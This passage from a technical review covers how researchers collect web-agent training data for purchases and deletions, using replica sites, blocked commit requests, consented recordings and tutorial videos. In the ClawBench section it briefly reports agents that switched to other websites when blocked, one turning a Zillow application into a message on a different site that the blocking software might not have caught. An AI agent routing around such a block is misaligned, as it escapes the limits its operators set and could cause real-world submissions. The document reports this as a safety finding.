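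Keeping only successful sessions, as Xiao and colleagues did with the practice sessions they generated in WebWorld, could do more damage. Suppose 100 sessions reach "Place order" with an expired card, and WebWorld correctly declines 60 and wrongly confirms 40. If the agents give up after a refusal, the filter removes the 60 sessions with the correct outcome and keeps the 40 with the wrong one. The filter would also keep sessions in which an agent entered another card after a refusal and then succeeded, and these would be the most useful.

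False successes can also mislead an agent that looks ahead before acting. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, an agent standing at a bin needed to pick up a CD from it. Its simulator predicted that walking to the bin, where it already was, would reveal the CD. This raised the useless move's score from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 for picking up the CD. With the game's actual response instead of the prediction, the move's score fell to 5.04.

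When Chen and Chen gave Qwen3.8-27B predictions that reversed the true outcomes, it chose impossible actions in 12.4% of decisions, up from 3.7% without predictions. Chu and colleagues warn that search and planning will systematically exploit a simulator's loopholes, so an agent that considers many plans may be especially likely to find ones that work only in simulation.

Agents can still benefit from an inaccurate simulator. Over complete games, Qwen3.8-27B's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. Yet when it checked a place where it had predicted the object it was looking for, the object was missing about two thirds of the time. Most of the gain seems to have come from reminding the agent of what it had already seen, since notes that only repeated earlier observations raised the rate to 87.3%.

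Practice in WebWorld helped too, most of all on WebArena's forum, where an agent built on Qwen3-8B went from completing 5.0% of tasks to 23.3%. Forum tasks include posting, so a bias towards success doesn't stop agents from learning at least some destructive actions. But posts on that forum normally go through, so optimistic predictions about them would mostly have been right. The agent gained only 3.6 percentage points on shopping tasks, although it started from a higher rate there. The published scores don't show whether any of the shopping tasks involved a refused order.

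## Replica websites as a source of the missing transitions

An agent can place an order or delete an account on a replica website without harming anyone. The site has its own database and invented customers, so a click on "Place order" changes only records that nobody else uses.

On a replica website, researchers can repeat a destructive action such as deleting an account. They save a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole database, before a session and restore it afterwards to reset the site. The deleted account then exists again, and the next agent can delete it from the same starting point. The researchers can also read the server state before and after the click, which they can't do on somebody else's live site.

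### Producing one destructive transition

Suppose a team wants to record Alice, an invented customer, buying the last desk lamp in a replica shop. A program first seeds (fills) the database with products, users and their histories. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 153 replicas. Its instructions for building them call for four standard users on every site, with past orders, saved addresses, payment methods or whatever else suits the site. Without that history, an agent would have no orders to cancel or addresses to delete.

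The team then takes the snapshot. WebHarbor's sites keep their data in SQLite, a database system that stores everything in one file, so a snapshot can be an ordinary file copy.

An agent logs in to a replica shopping site as Alice, adds a lamp to the cart and goes to the checkout, where a recorder saves the page. When the agent clicks "Place order", the browser submits the order, and the replica's own code accepts or refuses it. The recorder then saves the page that follows.

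Finally, a program compares the database with the snapshot row by row. For Alice's order, the comparison might look like this:

```
orders       added     row 58: Alice, desk lamp, 1, $20, "placed"
products     changed   row 12: stock 1 -> 0
cart_items   deleted   row 91: Alice, desk lamp, 1
```

A rule or a language model can then check that these are the changes the task called for and that nothing else changed, such as Alice's password. Afterward, the team resets the site. WebHarbor's instructions require the restored database to match the original byte for byte. This is difficult because running the seeding program a second time can alter SQLite's internal bookkeeping even when it adds no data.

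With the notation used earlier for pages, actions and server state, the finished record is

$$(s_t,\; a_t,\; s_{t+1},\; \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \text{diff}(z_t, z_{t+1})$$

where diff is the row-by-row comparison. A recording from a live site has only the first three parts.

WebHarbor compares the database at the start and end of a whole session, which is enough to judge whether an agent completed its task. A simulator has to learn which click caused which change, so a team would need to copy the database before and after each commit request. That seems practical, since resetting a WebHarbor site takes less than seven seconds on average.

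Resets would also let a team record several outcomes of the same click. The team could restore the snapshot, set the lamp's stock to zero after the checkout page has loaded, and click "Place order" again. It could also repeat the click with an expired card or login session. But the team would choose how often each outcome occurs, so the frequencies in the data would be only as accurate as its knowledge of real shops.

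### Stored copies can't process an order

A stored copy of a website is a set of saved pages with no working server behind them. It can return any saved page, but it has no saved response to a new order. Even if it returned an old confirmation page, the order history would stay as it was on the day of the recording. The WebHarbor team points out that the original Mind2Web dataset relies on stored pages, which limits how freely an agent can explore. OpenAI's offline training environment of October 2026 consists of indexed and cached content, which can't include the result of a new purchase.

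Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured something close to this difference on websites they generated. One version of their software followed links and accepted typing but never changed the database. Its agreement with a reference run was 71.5%, compared with 96.3% for the version that did change it.

### Fara-1.5 and its six replicas

Fara-1.5, the successor to Fara-7B, appeared in June 2026. It learned to continue past a critical point once the user has approved the step. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wanted to add examples that their earlier data lacked, such as successful logins, confirmed purchases and sent messages.

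In their announcement of the models, Awadallah and colleagues explain that an agent can, for example, search for open internships on a live site, but applying for one requires a real login and can't be undone. They therefore built six replica websites, covering email, calendars, media streaming, managing machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

The team built each replica from recordings of people using the kind of site it wanted to copy. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, turned the recordings into a specification and then into a working site with its own pages, server program and SQLite database. The first version typically had buttons that did nothing, failed to handle some edge cases and changed data inconsistently. After three to five rounds of people reporting faults and the agent repairing them, the replica behaved on the surface like the site in the recordings.

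The coding agent also wrote a program that filled the database from a story about an invented user. The email replica holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads, calendar invitations and recurring colleagues. A language model then proposed tasks. It could query the database and browse the site, so it could base a task on a message that was in the inbox.

GPT-5.4 carried out the tasks, and a simulated user answered its questions. If a task changed data, software compared the database before and after the session, and a language model judged whether the agent had made the intended changes and no others. An agent that sent the right email but also deleted a thread would fail. If a task only asked for information, the judge compared the agent's answer with one prepared in advance. According to Awadallah and colleagues, judging from database changes produced fewer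 labelling errors than their method for live sites, which has no access to stored data.

A correct session still had to pass two more checks before it entered the training data. One removed sessions with too many unnecessary actions. The other was for whether the agent had consulted the user when it should have. The agent was supposed to act without asking if the user had authorized the irreversible action, described the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. For example, it was supposed to submit a form if the user had written "You can submit it" and given every detail. If any of the three conditions was not met, the agent generally had to ask first.

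The old restrictions still applied on live websites. Before the simulated user answered a question, another language model checked whether the answer could lead to a real login, checkout, message, public post or final booking. If so, the software stopped the session and discarded it. Nearly all the destructive transitions in Fara-1.5's training data should therefore come from the replicas. One group of form-filling and user-interaction sessions, which makes up 12.5% of the data, may be an exception, because it is unclear how many of those forms the agents submitted, or where.

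The replicas supplied 12.8% of the training data, or about 250,000 samples. Most or all of these samples are single steps from a session. Live browsing supplied 60% of the data. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that three agents completed on the six replicas. Fara-1.5-9B is the middle-sized model of the new family.

| Replica | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 16.4 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
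| Calendar | 11.6 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| Stream | 21.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| ML | 11.5 | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| Stay | 18.0 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| Scheduler | 34.3 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| Average | 18.8 | 71.8 | 79.4 |

The 53-point gap between the two Fara models can't all be due to the replicas. Fara-1.5 also has a newer base model and learned from better live sessions. Fara-7B had learned to stop before irreversible actions, so it would probably have failed tasks that required one, however well it could otherwise use the site.

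None of the published comparisons appears to train the same model with and without the six replicas. The closest is a test with four additional replicas, which imitate the recipe site Allrecipes, Apple's website, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It compared a model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites with one trained on that data plus sessions on the four replicas. On the corresponding live websites, the success rate was 73.4% without the replica sessions and 83.4% with them, and the gains on individual sites ranged from 5 to 13.5 percentage points.

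Practice on a replica can therefore carry over to the original, although some of the gain may come from having more training data. The test also provides little evidence about purchases and deletions, because its tasks came from WebVoyager, a benchmark in which agents mostly look things up on 15 live websites. By the WebHarbor team's count, only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks explicitly asks the agent to sign in. The four replicas could have had completely wrong rules for deleting a repository without affecting the result.

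### Larger collections of replicas

Six sites are very few compared with the open web. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, tried to recreate well over a hundred, as did the WebHarbor team. Zhang and colleagues generated 500 sites that don't copy any particular original. The table's live-site results come from different tasks and base models, so they show whether each method helped but not which is best. Online-Mind2Web is a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites.

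| Project | Sites | Starting material | Main quality check | Success on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5 (June) | 6, plus 4 for a test | Recordings of people using such sites | 3 to 5 rounds of human review | 73.4% to 83.4% on four sites |
| Chae and colleagues (March) | 149 reported, 97 used in training | Screenshots | Testing by the coding agent, then human ratings of a sample | 13.2% to 20.5% and 11.4% to 24.6% on Online-Mind2Web, for two base models |
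| WebHarbor (November) | 153 | Visits to the live site and a list of tasks | 2 to 3 rounds of human review | 47.0% to 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web |
| Zhang and colleagues (August) | 500 | A written description of a type of site | Automatic checks and repairs | Not tested |

Chae and colleagues gave a coding agent screenshots of a website and asked it to build a complete working version, including the database. Each site took an average of 83.5 minutes to build and cost an average of $3.60. Their total of 149 sites doesn't match their analysis of failures, which starts with 136 sites and removes 39 to reach the 97 used in training.

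Four graduate students tested a sample. Functions such as signing up, logging in and searching worked about 90% of the time, and 90% of the tasks were possible. The programs that checked whether an agent had succeeded were right for only 76% of the tasks. The most common cause of errors was a faulty reset that filled the database with new random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. A simulator's training data from such a site could include orders that vanish or prices that change for no reason.

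The evidence that these replicas help on live sites is mixed. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, they raised success from 13.2% to 20.5%, while an existing collection of agent sessions lowered it to 11.4%. With a small Llama model, success was 24.6% with the replicas and 24.1% with the existing collection. Chae and colleagues attribute the collection's strong result to an overlap between its data and the benchmark.

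WebHarbor relied much more on people. Over about five months, 57 volunteers worked with coding agents that explored each live site in a real browser, built a replica and extended it until every task worked. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, so reviewers compared each replica with the original and carried out every task themselves. Each round of review took one to two hours per site.

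WebHarbor is also the most useful source of destructive actions. Of its 3,518 tasks, 1,253 change stored data and 448 are transactions or bookings, spread over 95 sites. In one task, an agent compares two saved cabins on a replica of Airbnb, books the first one and reports the confirmation code. In another, it asks pest controllers for quotes, hires one, marks the job as complete and posts a review. For a task that changes data, a program can compare the database with its starting state and reject the session if any unrelated row or field has changed.

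The team then compared training on replicas with training on live sites. Two agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and were trained with the same method on a similar number of tasks, one on 704 live websites and the other on 123 replicas. The replica-trained agent scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, whose sites the team had kept out of its training, and the live-trained agent scored 74.1%. On Online-Mind2Web the scores were 70.4% and 67.0%. The figures for the live-trained agent come from an earlier paper and websites change over time, so the smaller difference may mean little. At least for ordinary browsing, training on replicas seems to be no worse than training on live sites.

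Zhang and colleagues started from descriptions of six kinds of site, including shops, banks and government services. Sites that a language model generated in one attempt often looked plausible but didn't work. Only 48.6% of their tasks could be completed, compared with 94.8% after automatic checks and repairs.

Their sites handle commit requests in an unusual way. The designers mark each control that changes stored data, such as a button that submits an order. When an agent uses one, a language model proposes a change $\delta$ to the database, and fixed rules decide whether to accept it:

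$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} z_t \oplus \delta & \text{if } \delta \text{ passes every check} \\ z_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means applying the change to the database. The checks require that the current state allows the action, that the change affects only the fields this control may alter, and that the result fits the database's format and general rules, such as permissions. Without these checks, the share of database updates that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the trained agent's success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

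Such checks can stop an order from changing another customer's address. They can't establish whether a real shop would have accepted the order.

### Rules that the builders had to invent

Suppose a team copies a shop without buying anything there. It can see the checkout page but not what the shop does after the commit request, so a person or a coding agent has to invent that part. A plausible first attempt would be:

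```
if the cart is empty:  show "Your cart is empty"
otherwise:             save the order, empty the cart, show a confirmation
```

This rule doesn't depend on the card, the stock or the delivery address, so every order with something in the cart succeeds. The database comparison confirms each order because it checks only that the replica followed its own rules. The training data now contain thousands of purchases but no information about when a real shop refuses one.

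Extra recordings from the same replica don't fix this. Let $P_{\text{real}}$, $P_{\text{replica}}$ and $P_\theta$ be the probabilities of each possible next page on the real site, on the replica and in the simulator. Let $d$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Then

$$d(P_{\text{real}}, P_\theta) \;\le\; d(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{replica}}) + d(P_{\text{replica}}, P_\theta)$$

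More data can shrink the last term, which measures the simulator's error in learning the replica, but not the distance between the replica and the real site. If the real shop refuses 10% of orders and the replica refuses none, a simulator that has learned the replica perfectly still gives refusals a probability of 0 instead of 0.1.

The projects differ in how much the builders had to guess. Chae and colleagues worked from screenshots, so the coding agent's model, GPT-5.2, must have supplied most of the hidden rules from its general knowledge. A simulator's base model has probably learned much the same from similar text, so the replica's purchases may add little. The replicas may also lack payments altogether. The interface used by the team's checking programs excludes payment flows, and a published sample task about a moving-supplies shop ends with the cart's subtotal. The team also recommends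 limiting how faithfully replicas reproduce sensitive workflows. This is sensible protection against misuse, but it would keep payments out of replicas much as bans on payment keep them out of live recordings.

WebHarbor's coding agents were told to record the forms that change data on the live site, but not whether to submit them. For most of the sites, a language model proposed many of the workflows from its knowledge of common web services, and people then revised them. A reviewer who has never booked a cabin on the original site can't easily tell whether the replica's confirmation page is right, though some reviewers may have known from their own purchases.

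Fara-1.5's replicas have a better basis because people were first recorded using the original kind of site. Anyone can send an email to themselves or delete their own calendar entry, so the recordings could easily have included such actions. Booking a place to stay on a marketplace costs money, and it is unclear whether anybody did so. The email and calendar replicas are probably more reliable for destructive actions than the marketplace replica.

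The way teams build replicas also favours successful actions. WebHarbor's coding agents add whatever a task needs until the task works, and Zhang and colleagues repair a site until every task has at least one route to completion. Both methods will supply a missing "Place order" button, but neither will add a reason to refuse an order unless a task depends on it. WebHarbor's agents do, however, test empty and malformed forms.

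### Where guessing is unnecessary or harmless

Some replicas run the same software as real sites. WebArena's code-hosting site runs on GitLab and its shop runs on Magento, both of which real businesses use. When an agent deletes a project on WebArena's GitLab, GitLab's own code determines whether the deletion is allowed and what else is deleted with it, so researchers don't have to guess the result. A team could also connect a test shop to Stripe's sandbox and use its fake card numbers to produce realistic declines. But researchers can build such replicas only from software they can install, and they would still have to invent each shop's settings, such as where it delivers.

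Public documentation can supply other rules. GitHub publishes its rules on forks and on restoring repositories, so a coding agent could build them into a replica without deleting anything on GitHub. Few shops describe their refusals in as much detail.

The guessed rules may also be good enough, because websites resemble each other. WebHarbor provides some evidence for this from WebArena, whose software the WebHarbor team didn't write. Practice with guessed rules apparently helped with WebArena's real ones. The agent trained on replicas scored 21.4 percentage points higher than the one trained on live sites on transaction tasks, and 10.5 points higher on tasks that change stored data.

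That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of replicas. Over all 226 WebArena tasks in the test, training on live sites lowered the starting model's success rate from 26.1% to 20.4%, while training on replicas raised it only to 28.8%. When the agents had to log in themselves, the replica-trained agent solved just one of 26 forum tasks. These scores also measure task completion, which an agent can learn on a replica where no card is ever declined.

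A website's owner doesn't need to guess its rules. Companies often keep a test version of their site, where they try out changes before customers see them, and this version can run the real rules on invented customers. An owner who wants agents to order correctly has some reason to share it, though sharing it could reveal how the company detects fraud. The owner's permission would also settle whether the site may be copied. Chae and colleagues encourage others to clone only sites whose owners agree, and the WebHarbor team acknowledges that third parties may hold rights to the designs and images it copied. None of the four projects reports using a test version from an owner.

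Guessed rules are probably adequate when a purchase or deletion goes normally, but much less reliable for refusals, delayed effects and rules specific to one site.

### From training agents to training simulators

All four teams built their sites to train agents, which learn something different from a recording than simulators do. Fara-1.5's training loss covers only the agent's written thoughts and actions. The model receives the page that follows a click as input for the next step, but is never trained to predict it.

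Nobody appears to have trained a web world model on the destructive transitions from any of these four collections. Several earlier simulators, including one of DynaWeb's, were trained on WebArena sessions that may contain posts and deletions, but their developers didn't report separately how well the simulators predicted those transitions.

The existing agent sessions may already contain many useful examples. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a system that called a language model at every step made 17.8 calls per session, while one that called it only for changes to stored data made 2.3. About one step in eight therefore changed the database. If the same were true of Fara-1.5's replicas, their 250,000 steps would include roughly 32,000 such changes. This is a very rough estimate, and many would be mild changes, such as adding an item to a cart.

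Even 32,000 changes on six sites would show a simulator only six sets of rules. Awadallah and colleagues argue that a variety of environments matters more than the volume of data, and this is likely true for simulators too. WebHarbor's 95 sites with transactions or bookings would be a more varied source, provided that the coding agents that built them didn't give them all the same simple checkout.

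Training a simulator would also require selecting the recordings differently. Fara-1.5's filters keep only successful sessions without wasted steps, so they probably remove many examples of declined cards and repeated clicks on "Place order", which a simulator needs. A text-based simulator would need each page saved as an accessibility tree, whereas Fara-1.5 works from screenshots.

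## Recording purchases and deletions on real websites

A replica can apply only the rules its builders know or guess. Finding out how a real shop responds to a click on "Place order" requires placing an order or finding a recording of one. Several projects have recorded people or agents on the way to a purchase, but most of the recordings stop just before the shop responds.

### Blocking the commit request

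*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying products, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live platforms. Software blocked only the commit request, so that no order or application would reach the company.

For each task, a human annotator works through the whole task in a recording browser and identifies the commit request by its address, HTTP method and the data it must contain. When an agent later attempts the task, the software compares every outgoing request with that description. If one matches, the software saves its data and blocks the request before it reaches the server. All other requests, such as page loads, searches and logins, go through as usual.

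The agents acted for an invented customer with a fake credit card, and each run had a disposable email address for opening accounts. The recordings include video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its individual browser actions.

This method works only if blocking a single request is enough to prevent the harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with any of the following:

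- a paid subscription, or a real payment without a safe point at which to block it
- changes to account settings that the software couldn't contain
- several irreversible steps in a row
- a compulsory phone code or identity document.

They also dropped tasks that only look something up and sites that were unavailable or restricted to certain regions.

In all 153 annotators' runs, the software blocked the right request and never blocked ordinary navigation. This was a fairly easy test, because the annotators had apparently identified the requests in those same runs. Agents behave less predictably. On the skincare shop Soko Glam, the software reacted to a request that the checkout page sent while an agent was still filling in the form. The request had no street address, city or phone number, and it didn't place an order. The recording ends partway through the street name. Blocking a request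 can end a run, so the false alarm may have caused the early stop, though Zhang and colleagues present this as an agent that failed to commit.

The opposite error, failing to stop a real submission, could harm someone. Some agents switched to another website when the intended one blocked them, and one turned a rental application meant for the housing site Zillow into a contact message on a different site. The software checked for Zillow's request, so it might not have stopped that message if the agent sent it.

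Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of harm. Besides the commit requests, the agents' runs produced 177,687 requests with methods that can change stored data, or about 145 per run. Nearly all of them were for advertising and tracking, security checks, or data queries that only read. Only 464 had names that suggested a commitment, such as "submit" or "payment", and none of these turned out to do anything irreversible. The search could have missed a message sent under another name.

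### What the page shows after a blocked order

In a blocked transition, the page that followed is replaced by $m_t$, the data in the commit request:

$$\text{ordinary transition: } (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{blocked transition: } (s_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The server never receives the order, so it can't accept or refuse it. What the browser shows next comes from code already running in the browser, and may be an endless loading symbol or a connection error. ClawBench's grading rules therefore accept runs in which the block prevented a success page from appearing.

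In one published run, an agent sent the insurance site Insurify a complete request for quotes. The request fit the description of those to be blocked, but the results page still appeared. The site may have gone to that page without waiting for a reply, or earlier requests may have already sent the same information.

A simulator trained on what the browser showed after a purchase or deletion was blocked would learn the effects of the blocking software. A team using these recordings should end them at the request that would have committed the action.

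The earlier pages are still useful because they include checkout forms and delivery charges, which crawlers rarely reach, and any refusals that come before the final click. Insurify, for example, rejected a Toronto postcode, and the agent had to enter a US one. The blocked request also shows which click commits the action. On GitHub, it would show that the second "Delete this repository" button, not the first, deletes the repository.

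The recordings may also include some real refusals of the fake card. The grading rules require agents to try it, with the expectation that the payment will fail. If a shop checked the card before the commit request, the recording could include its error message. But all these refusals would be for a card that never worked, so they would provide little information about customers whose cards have expired.

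Agents were an expensive way to collect commit requests. Only 111 of their 1,224 runs triggered the block, across 35 tasks. Based on the published average costs, the runs cost about $2,700 in total model fees, or roughly $24 per blocked request. People took a median of less than four and a half minutes per task.

Success rates don't reliably predict how many commit requests a team would collect. The rates imply that about 215 runs passed, so at least 100 passed without triggering the block. One reason is that an agent could pass by completing every step before a phone check. The best of the eight models completed 33.3% of the tasks in April 2026. Newer agents would probably get further, but the data would still lack the server's response.

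### Test payments and throwaway accounts

To record how a real website responds to a purchase or deletion, researchers have to let the commit request through, so they need places where it harms no one. Whether anyone outside the team has to do extra work or bear a loss is a better test of this than whether the team can undo the action. A hotel may turn away another guest before the team cancels its booking. Deleting a GitHub account is permanent, but it harms no one if a researcher created the account for the study.

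Payment test modes meet this standard when the researchers run the shop themselves or its owner lets them use a test version. With Stripe's fake card numbers, they could record the next page and the order history after each kind of declined or disputed payment. But in their own shop, they would have to invent the other rules and choose how often payments fail, just as the builders of a replica do.

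For deletions, researchers can use their own accounts on the real service. A recording on GitHub might go as follows:

1. Create a private repository with a few labelled issues, and fork it from a second account.
2. Record the settings page, both clicks on "Delete this repository", and the pages that follow.
3. Open the fork from the second account and record whether it still exists.
4. Restore the repository and record what comes back.

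Every page in this recording would come from GitHub's own servers, including pages that show effects the first account can't see. The team could record a refused deletion by trying to delete an account that is the only owner of an organization. On other services, the team could send emails between its own addresses or delete its own calendar entries.

This approach is slow to extend to more sites because each one needs accounts, something to delete and a plan for what to check afterwards. Many services also try to block automated users. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 failed runs by their best agent and found that anti-bot measures had stopped 8 and that 5 had got stuck at a login or sign-up. People would probably have less trouble, and recording by hand means no program has to be disguised as a person. A site's terms may still restrict test accounts.

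New accounts are also unusually easy to delete because they have no unpaid bills, parcels on the way or shared files. Recordings of deleting them would therefore make deletion look simpler than it often is. Researchers would have to create these complications before they could record them.

Buying from ordinary shops and asking for refunds would cover many more sites, but the shops would still pay to handle the orders. A merchant could agree to this in advance, perhaps for a fee. Without such an agreement, it is better to record purchases that somebody wants to make anyway.

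### Recordings of real shoppers

For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited frequent Amazon customers who planned to buy something in the following weeks and asked them to shop normally for four weeks. A browser extension saved their actions with the page's HTML and a screenshot. The full dataset contains 692 sessions from 51 people. Any orders they placed were genuine, so sellers did not have to handle fake ones.

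The extension did not record login pages, account profiles or checkout details. Wang and colleagues instead inferred a purchase from a click on "Proceed to checkout", "Buy now" or a subscription button. The cleaned dataset has 321 of these clicks, but not the pages that showed whether Amazon accepted or refused the orders. Some shoppers probably changed their minds at the checkout, so there are likely fewer orders than clicks labelled "purchase".

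The team also split the recordings into sessions at these clicks. If a shopper's card was declined and they went back to the cart, the data would probably show a new session starting there, with no record of the failed payment.

In *SIMTRACE*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) started from the activity logs of real online shops. They, too, counted a session as a "checkout" if the customer went to the checkout, whether or not an order followed. They replaced customer and product identifiers with codes, and described products only by category and price range. A coding agent then built an imitation of each shop, where a language-model agent re-enacted the sessions.

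The resulting data protect customers' privacy, and models trained on them predicted purchases about as well as models trained on real data. However, only the sequence of actions comes from real customers, while the pages come from the imitation shops. A confirmation page from these shops would therefore be no better evidence than one from any other replica.

Companies that process orders know how many they refuse and why. They could publish those counts without releasing any customer's pages. The counts wouldn't give a simulator examples of what a refusal looks like, but they would provide the frequencies that test shops and replicas lack.

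Tools for recording people on many sites already exist. *GESIS Surf* (2026) describes an open-source system that records consenting participants' ordinary browsing across windows and tabs. The recorder in *TEC* (2026) works on any web page and excludes password fields by default. It also keeps failed attempts at tasks, which would be useful for a simulator, but the tasks involve answering questions rather than making purchases.

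The usual privacy precautions steer participants away from the pages a simulator needs. *SearchLog* (2026) advises researchers to avoid personal accounts and passwords. For *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), 26 people received $10 each to browse with a separate browser profile, and the extension was set to start recording only on sites from a fixed list. These precautions are sensible, but a person in a fresh profile has no saved cards and isn't logged in to any shops.

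A purchase study could record the confirmation page and mask the private details instead of skipping the page. A masked page might look like this:

```
heading  "Thank you, your order has been placed"
text     "Order number ORDER_1"
text     "Delivery to NAME_1, ADDRESS_1"
text     "Card ending in CARD_1"
```

The extension should mask personal details on the participant's own computer, before uploading anything. It should use the same placeholder for the same address on every page, so that a simulator can learn that the checkout address reappears on the confirmation. Automatic masking will miss some details. Wang and colleagues checked their data by hand after running a masking program, and a study of checkouts would need at least as much care. The participant's consent doesn't cover other people whose details appear, such as the recipient of a gift.

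Even a successful study of this kind would yield few refusals. If all 321 purchase clicks in the cleaned OPeRA data had submitted orders, and Amazon had refused one in ten, the data would contain about 32 refusals, all from one shop. More participants, shopping wherever they liked, would give a more useful variety of refusals.

### Tutorial videos

Many people have already published recordings of themselves using software. Xie, Fei and colleagues (*T2T Technical Report*, 2026) turned 16,974 public tutorial videos into 45,049 trajectories with 937,912 steps. The videos cover 2,349 web domains, far more than any of the replica collections.

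For videos made on computers, a program first finds the stretches in which the cursor is visible. It then looks for moments when part of the screen changes and saves a frame from before and after each one. GPT-5.5 uses these frames, other frames from the video and any transcript to infer what the presenter did. The resulting data includes 785,483 examples in which a model must predict how the screen changes after an action, as a simulator does. Xie and colleagues didn't train their own agent on these examples, so its improved scores don't show how useful the examples would be.

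Tutorial presenters can finish actions that a crawler must avoid, because they usually work in their own accounts. A tutorial on closing an account or refunding an order may well show the page that follows the final click. The published statistics sort steps by type, such as clicks and typing, so readers can't tell from them how many steps are destructive. The most common programs on the web and desktop lists include Visual Studio Code and Microsoft Excel, which suggests that much of the data covers office work and programming.

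Failures are probably rare in instructional videos. Someone explaining how to buy a plane ticket is likely to cut footage of a declined card, unless the video is about declined cards. Presenters may also stop before paying or use a demonstration shop.

The processing could lose some of the purchases that remain. The program gives less weight to changes that affect the whole screen, so that it doesn't mistake video cuts and scrolling for actions. An order confirmation often replaces the whole page, so the program may rank that moment too low to save it as a pair of frames. GPT-5.5 could still notice the click in the ordinary frames, which are less sharp and about a second apart.

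Confirmation dialogs are a particular problem because they vanish when the user clicks. Xie and colleagues handle this by searching backwards for a frame in which the button is still visible. If the software can't locate the button, it removes the click from the trajectory and keeps only a description of it in the history of later steps, so the trajectory could lack the final click on "Delete".

GPT-5.5 also writes the description of each change. It is instructed to describe what visibly changed on the screen, but this field is described in the dataset's documentation as the "expected post-condition". If the model sometimes writes what should have happened instead, the data will record some failed actions as successes. Xie and colleagues checked quality mainly with automated tests, so a useful first step would be to have people check a sample of destructive clicks against the original videos.

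Privacy also needs separate work. The published filters remove videos with too little activity or with arrows and boxes drawn over the controls, but they don't target names, email addresses or order details. The presenters made their videos public but didn't necessarily agree to this use, and the videos may show other people's details.

### SeerGuard's invented consequences

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage on mobile phones. In *SeerGuard*, they trained a model that reads a screenshot and a proposed action, describes the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. They write that collecting risky phone actions on a large scale is "practically infeasible due to technical, ethical, and legal constraints".

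The team used several substitutes. A language model added safety labels and descriptions of the next screen to existing recordings of ordinary phone use. The team also collected a small set of risky actions by hand, including unauthorized payments and malicious comments. GPT-4o invented safe and unsafe actions for 100 popular apps and described their likely consequences. The final training set had 148,000 examples, of which about 33,000 came from phone screens and 8,000 were invented descriptions of phone actions. The rest were general safety texts and yes-or-no questions about the next screen.

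The published samples of invented data also stop before any payment or submission goes through. In one, the user wants to buy a T-shirt, the agent clicks the checkout button, and the predicted result is that the payment page appears. In another, the agent types a card number into PayPal, and the number is then "ready for submission". Even if the samples continued, they would show only GPT-4o's predictions of what an app would do.

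The invented examples made little difference to how well risk was recognized. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with more general safety text, the F1 score for detecting unsafe sessions, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 0.711. The score for finding the first unsafe step fell slightly, from 0.402 to 0.390.

The full model predicted ordinary screens better than its base model, correctly answering 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70.2%. People answered 83.2% correctly. These scores don't show whether the model can predict the outcome of a payment. SeerGuard's approach may be good enough for a warning system, which only has to recognize that a payment is about to happen, but a simulator also has to show whether the payment succeeded.

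### Comparison of the methods

A shop in test mode gives the most complete record of payments, and researchers' own accounts give the most complete record of deletions. But neither shows how often real customers run into problems. Recordings of consenting shoppers could show this if they included the confirmation page, so that page is probably the most valuable thing to add to existing studies. The table describes what each method can capture, with figures from the projects that have tried it.

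| Method | Pages before the commit | Server's answer | Failures | Later effects | Number of sites | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the commit request | Yes | No | Only those before the commit | No | 144 in ClawBench | Annotators; sites' terms still apply |
| Own shop in payment test mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, on demand | Yes, including disputes | Few | Shop owner, if not the team |
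| Researchers' own accounts | Yes | Yes | Those the team can set up | Yes, if the team checks again | Grows slowly | Nobody else's data, but sites' terms apply |
| Real purchases with refunds | Yes | Yes | Whatever happens to occur | Yes, including the refund | Potentially many | Merchant, ideally in advance |
| Consented shopping recordings | Yes, but not OPeRA's checkout pages | Possible, but not in OPeRA | Possible, but not in OPeRA | Possible in long studies | 1 in OPeRA | Every shopper |
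| Real logs re-enacted in imitation shops | Imitations only | No | No | No | 5 in SimTrace | Shop, and customers where the law requires it |
| Tutorial videos | Often | If the presenter shows it | Probably few | Rarely | 2,349 web domains in T2T | Unclear for videos already public |

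## Putting the missing transitions into a simulator

Once a team has recorded several thousand purchases and deletions on replica websites and in its own accounts, it can add them to the simulator's training data, or it can write the rules it infers from them into code that runs alongside the model. Some actions will still be missing, and the simulator needs a way to signal that it can't predict their results.

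### Rules written in code

Wu and colleagues built AutoWebWorld's artificial websites from finite state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. A state consists of the current page and a set of fields, such as the search text or the contents of the cart. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take effect, and effects, which change particular fields. In simplified form, a rule for deleting a photo album might read:

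```
action         delete_album
precondition   delete_confirmed = true
effect         remove selected_album from albums
next page      album_list
```

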